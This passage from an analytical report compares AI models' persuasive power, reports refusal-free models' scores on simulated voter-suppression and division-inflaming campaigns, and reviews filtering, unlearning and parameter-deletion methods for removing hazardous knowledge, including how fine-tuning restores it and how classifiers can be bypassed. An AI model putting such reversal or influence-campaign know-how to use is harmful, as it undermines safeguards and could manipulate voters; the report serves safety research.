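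Even the differences between topics may have little to do with the model's skill. In the health studies, the cards that the comparison group read were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and this made the model look less effective. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive there. Results also varied by country, particularly between India and the other two.

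Chen and colleagues compared several models, so their data are better suited to the question. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model on both political issues, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. If the rankings on the two issues were unrelated, they would match one time in 24. Claude also led on both issues in the first experiment, although the order below it changed slightly. This suggests that some models are better persuaders in general, at least within politics. It is still unknown whether the same models would lead in selling investments or in romance fraud.

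DeepMind's advice is sound in any case. A developer who wants to know how much harm a model could do in finance should test it in finance. But a weak result on health is not a good reason to expect a weak result elsewhere, so it can't support the claim that narrow competence limits manipulation in general.

### Short-term persuasion and lasting manipulation

Most of these experiments measured people's views within minutes of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. An initial effect of nine points would therefore shrink to three or four. Most of the effect had faded, but a month is a long time for a nine-minute conversation to influence someone's views.

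An AI designed to persuade could have a larger initial effect. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30% of the AI's factual claims would be inaccurate. They did not measure how long an effect of that size would last.

They also warn that people may not sit through long political arguments when nobody is paying them. Participants in an experiment agree to talk, and many would ignore the same chatbot on a website. Real manipulators have to get a victim's attention and keep it. A romance scammer may have to maintain a false identity for months, notice when the victim becomes suspicious and choose the right moment to ask for money. None of the experiments here tested anything like that.

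A model could therefore be very good at changing opinions in one conversation and still be bad at prolonged deception. Another model, used for fraud, might win few arguments but be patient and pleasant to talk to. Prolonged deception gives a model more opportunities to learn about its victim, but also more chances to make a mistake that reveals the fraud. It may well require more understanding than a short political argument does.

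### Whether hacking and manipulation improve together

Models have quickly become better at hacking. If their skill at manipulation came from the same general ability, it should have improved as well. A rough comparison is possible because Anthropic tested Opus 5 and three other models on both hacking and running a political influence campaign.

The test simulates several weeks of campaigning on social media. The model has to set up accounts, write posts, track their performance and deal with bans and posting limits. In one scenario, the campaign tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level, using versions of the models that it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests.

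| Model, without refusal training | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |

The figures are median scores. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was still well short of being able to run such an operation by itself, but did not specify what score would be enough. The fully trained models refused to take part.

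Skill at hacking and skill at running influence campaigns don't appear to increase together. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, according to Anthropic, but in the influence campaigns it scored only three points more in one scenario and half a point less in the other. However, Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the four models at both, so the two skills may still depend partly on some general ability.

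This comparison covers only four models from one company, which is too few to establish a pattern, and a score out of 32 can't be converted into a rate of successful attacks. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 might look larger on a harder test. More importantly, no real people read the posts, so the test provides little evidence of whether the campaign would change anyone's mind. It mostly measures planning and persistence, which hacking also requires.

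A better test would measure how well many models persuade real people and how well the same models build exploits. Some indirect evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave open models of different sizes the same final training and found that each tenfold increase in computation added only 1.8 points of persuasion. General progress may therefore improve persuasion more slowly than it has improved hacking, although larger size is only one source of that progress.

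Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of an influence campaign, but a government or company that already runs such campaigns has people who can provide it.

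## Whether a skill can be removed from a model and kept out

Claude Opus 5 became good at hacking even though Anthropic left security tasks out of its training. Anthropic attributes this to general gains in capability. A developer can go further by filtering all writing on a subject out of the training data, or by using unlearning to remove knowledge of the subject from a trained model. Researchers have tested several of these methods, mostly on biology and medicine. They have also measured how much of the knowledge fine-tuning brings back, which matters most for open-weight models.

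### Filtering out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and kept documents related to biological weapons out of the data for some of them. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of technical words. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to matter, and the program kept those.
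2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed the ones it classed as dangerous.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities with either version.

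They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtering still hindered learning after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added to finished models had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly weakened one of those safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 could run thousands more at little cost. They think good training material would be harder to get. The text they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might cost more.

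Filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on harmful subjects, stopped them from using the passage. However, no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

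The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the danger is a single fact, but a weaker one for hacking, where an attacker may already have the manual and want the model to do the work.

### Filtering out single words

An article about football may contain one paragraph on treating a torn ligament, and a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to make models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters ignorant of medicine but not of biology.

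They first labelled the medical words in a sample of documents and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, which helped it distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. When training the main model, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the missing word. In a milder version, they left the medical words in the input but did not train the model to predict them.

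The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with blanks scored close to chance on medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, and its results in other subjects did not noticeably change.

The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. With this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the smallest model used about 1/870 as much as the largest:

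(1,800 million / 61 million)² ≈ 870

A 7,000-fold reduction is outside that range, so the figure seems to be extrapolated to models smaller than any in the comparison. The advantage over document filtering is still very large.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to restore the largest models' knowledge. It took 13 times as much after filtering with blanks as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. That makes document filtering look much less durable than it did in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. One possible reason is that more of the unwanted text got past Rathi and Radford's filter.

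Filtering became more effective as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### Deleting the part of a model that holds a subject

Another approach is to confine what a model learns about the subject to parameters that the developer can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

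The researchers reserved a small part of each layer's parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. During training on some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method tolerates mistakes in the labels, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that a filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was unwanted. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, training on unlabelled text about the subject mostly changes that part too. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the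 model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total.

The method required 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict document filtering, compared with only 13 million after unlearning.

Wikipedia's biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Restoring the deleted knowledge took about two-thirds that much biology text, which is good evidence that most of the knowledge was really gone. But the models were tiny, and the researchers judged them by how well they predicted text, not by whether they could do anything with biology.

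### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, which makes it attractive to a developer who discovers a problem late. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of other text, then fine-tunes the model to reduce

total loss = forget loss + retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is high if its other abilities suffer. A widely used method called RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on the retain set the same. This is the method that was so much easier to reverse in the experiments on medicine and biology.

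*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can relearn a subject after unlearning. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters according to gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. Most unlearning methods suppress the model's current outputs on a subject but don't reduce the gradients through which it could learn that subject later.

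One test used a two-billion-parameter model and facts about 20 authors that it had never seen. The researchers first applied unlearning methods, then taught the model other facts about the same authors. With RMU, one of these methods, the model's score for reproducing these facts still rose from 0.032 to 0.257. Li and colleagues propose weakening the gradients before release, and their method resisted later training better than ordinary unlearning did.

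Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed research up to mid-2026. They defined true forgetting as making a model equivalent to one trained without the material it is meant to forget, and found that none of the methods they reviewed achieved it. They also concluded that the standard tests show whether a model has stopped giving certain answers, but not whether it has lost the knowledge.

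| Method | Largest model | Subject | Cost to other abilities | Fine-tuning needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | None found | More than 305 million tokens |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slightly worse at biology | 13 times as much text as after RMU |
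| Deleting reserved parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | 5–6% more computation | 92 million tokens |
| RMU unlearning (tested by Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | Not compared here | 13 million tokens |

The amounts of fine-tuning are not comparable between studies, because the models, subjects and definitions of recovery differ.

### Whether the results carry over to computer security

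The most durable results are in biology and medicine, which contain many facts that a model is unlikely to infer from other facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Some security knowledge is like this, but a model can learn much of the skill of hacking from ordinary programming.

Rathi and Radford draw a related distinction between text about a subject and text that improves a model's ability in it. Their classifier looks for the first kind, although a developer wants to remove the second. For example, a model may learn something useful for an attack from a discussion of why a program crashes, even if the discussion never mentions security. A filter that removed all such discussions would also remove much of the text that makes a model good at programming.

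Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. Security advice appears in many ordinary programming guides, so a filter would have to remove it without removing the rest of the guide. Token filtering is better suited to this than document filtering, but the experiments on medicine suggest that it still slightly reduces a model's ability in related subjects. Programming is closely related to hacking, and even a slight loss of programming ability could be commercially important.

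Experiments on unlearning have dealt with security directly. They mostly use the security part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous weapons and cyberattacks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, applied three unlearning methods to two models with seven and eight billion parameters. They compared forget sets from several sources:

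- **The expert set** came from the makers of WMDP, who selected suitable material by hand.
- **CTFTime** came from an earlier project that collected text from relevant sources and filtered it by length or keywords.
- **The AI-written textbook** came from GPT-4o-mini, which divided the subject into topics and wrote chapters for readers at different levels.

The table gives some of their results for Mistral 7B, the smaller model. Guessing would score about 25% on every test except mathematics.

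| Unlearning method and forget set | WMDP security questions | School mathematics | General knowledge | Ordinary computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| RMU, expert set | 24.4% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| RMU, CTFTime | 27.0% | 4.5% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Circuit breaking, expert set | 26.0% | 3.7% | 55.4% | 26.0% |
| Circuit breaking, CTFTime | 26.8% | 21.9% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
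| Circuit breaking, AI-written textbook | 23.9% | 47.7% | 57.4% | 33.7% |

Every combination in the table reduced the WMDP score to about chance, but the side effects varied widely. With RMU, the CTFTime set almost destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The model's general knowledge score didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage. The cause is unclear, but the CTFTime text may have contained a lot of step-by-step problem solving, which the model learned to avoid.

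Choosing the forget set carefully was not enough to protect the model's mathematical ability. Under circuit breaking, the expert set harmed it as much as CTFTime had under RMU, while the AI-written textbook harmed it very little. The effect of a forget set evidently depends on the unlearning method, so a developer has to test each combination.

The last column is the best evidence that attack knowledge is hard to separate from legitimate knowledge. Circuit breaking with the AI-written textbook barely lowered the mathematics score but roughly halved the score on ordinary computer security, which defenders need. RMU with the expert set avoided this loss, but fine-tuning quickly reversed RMU in the experiments on medicine and biology.

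A different method may better separate security knowledge from general computing knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) trained models to interpret harmful requests internally as if they were harmless. This greatly reduced a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's security questions, with a negligible effect on general computing questions. But the method changes how the model understands a request, and Easley and Farquhar describe their aim as stopping the harmful expression of knowledge, so the knowledge may still be in the model.

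Even if a developer could remove security knowledge cleanly, it would probably be easier to restore than knowledge of biological weapons. Technical reports on past attacks are public, so training text should be easier to collect. A model can also practise hacking on a computer, but it can't use one to learn which mutation makes a virus spread.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

WMDP questions are multiple choice, with four options each. O'Brien and colleagues stress that the biology questions test factual knowledge and don't directly measure the ability to cause harm. They also found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. To reduce the effect of such shortcuts, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options together.

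The security questions have the same basic limitation. Answering them means picking one of four options, whereas an attacker has to find a fault, write a program to exploit it, discover why the program fails and correct it, perhaps dozens of times. A model could know the name of every kind of fault and still be unable to do this. It could also do some of this work without knowing the names, by reading the code it is given.

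Mistral 7B also knew little to begin with. If it had known a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its score would have been

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.415, so k = 0.22

The model therefore knew about 22% of the answers before unlearning. A model this weak almost certainly could not build a modern exploit, so the experiment can't show whether unlearning would remove that ability from a model that had it.

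A better experiment would start with a model that can build exploits, apply unlearning, and repeat a practical test such as the Firefox one. It would then repeat the test after fine-tuning, and again with a security manual in the prompt. It would also need to measure programming ability, because the mathematics, trivia and general knowledge tests that Zhu and colleagues used don't require a model to write a working program.

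### Anthropic's attempt with Opus 4.7

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something similar on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. It wrote in the model's announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which presumably means reducing them without reducing other skills. The announcement does not give the method or an estimate of the effect.

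The available scores don't settle whether it worked. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's blog post about the model's system card, gives results from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known faults. Opus 4.7 scored 73%, its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 74%, and the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%.

On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 gained partial control in 45.2% of attempts, about twice Opus 4.6's 22.8%. It produced a complete exploit in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic made 250 attempts with each model, as it did in later tests, Opus 4.7 produced three complete exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

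Opus 4.7's CyberGym score does not establish that the reduction worked. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but no better at CyberGym. If hacking skill normally rises with programming skill, the reduction may have held it down. But Sonnet 5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 on the same test, and Anthropic has announced no such reduction for Sonnet 5, so a flat score can have other causes. The rise in partial control of Firefox suggests that the reduction did not work, unless the rise would have been even larger without it.

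Testing whether the attempted reduction worked would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained in the same way but without it. Opus 4.6 is not a good substitute for that copy because it differs from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. Opus 4.8 isn't one either. It did better on the Firefox test about six weeks later, but that might be because Anthropic had stopped the reduction, because general progress had overcome it, or because it had never had much effect.

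### Removing the ability to manipulate

Rathi and Radford write that developers want models that can help with good prose but not with disinformation campaigns. They tested their method on medicine, where it is much easier to tell which words belong to the subject.

A developer who wanted to keep a model from learning manipulation could start by filtering out fraudsters' scripts and manuals on psychological pressure. But people also try to persuade each other in advertisements, sermons, job applications, product reviews and the dialogue of novels. If a third of the training documents contained persuasion, even a perfect filter for it would remove a third of the documents, including honest arguments, which a useful model has to be able to understand and write.

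A narrower filter would keep honest persuasion and remove only manipulation, but the two often can't be distinguished from the text alone. "This offer ends tonight" is useful information if it's true but creates false urgency if it isn't, and a classifier that reads only the advertisement can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers also disagree about what counts as manipulation, so two careful developers could reasonably build different forget sets. WMDP doesn't help because its questions don't cover persuasion.

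Removing a model's knowledge of psychology would probably not be enough either. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts seemed to matter more for persuasion than information about the listener, and a developer can't remove every fact that might support an argument. Someone with user feedback might also restore part of the skill by selecting the most persuasive replies, a method those researchers used with a small model.

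Filtering toxic text, such as insults and threats, out of training data is a closer parallel than the work on biology. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models were trained on filtered data and then trained to behave safely. These models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on the toxic text. The team also tested models from one of the studies and found no consistent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning.

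Their explanation is that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. It may also need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Manipulation is similar in both respects. A model can flatter someone or invent a deadline without any specialist facts, and a model not trained on any text about fraud might be worse at warning a user who was being deceived. This is an inference from experiments on toxicity, so an experiment on persuasion could show otherwise.

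Developers could avoid the problem by training a system without human writing, or by restricting how it models minds, as in Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, but neither approach would produce anything like today's chatbots.

### Blocking requests while leaving the skill in place

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with classifiers that block some security requests, rather than relying on its attempt to reduce the model's security skills to make it safe. According to thezvi, the classifiers sort security requests into three groups. They block requests that rarely have an innocent purpose and those that have legitimate uses but could do serious harm, and they allow less risky requests that security workers make every day.

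Blocking leaves the skill in the model, so it is a safeguard rather than a limit on competence. Security professionals could apply for permission to use Opus 4.7 for work that the classifiers would otherwise block. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded this programme to three levels of access, with less blocking for people who qualify (Anthropic, 2026).

This arrangement lets defenders keep a useful tool, but it works only while the developer controls access. If someone steals the model, or the developer releases its parameters, anyone who has a copy can run it without the classifiers. Even when the developer controls access, a user whose dangerous request gets past a classifier has the model's full ability. A model that lacked the skill would be less useful to an attacker in both cases.

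Developers could combine the two approaches. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method produces two models from one training run, one with knowledge of the subject and one without, so a company could give the complete version only to people it trusts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing information. Removal can also make refusals easier to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one trained with blanks refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests.

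For hacking, the public version would have to be good at programming but bad at real attacks, even when an attacker gave it the target's code and a manual. None of the removal experiments described here tested a model for that combination.
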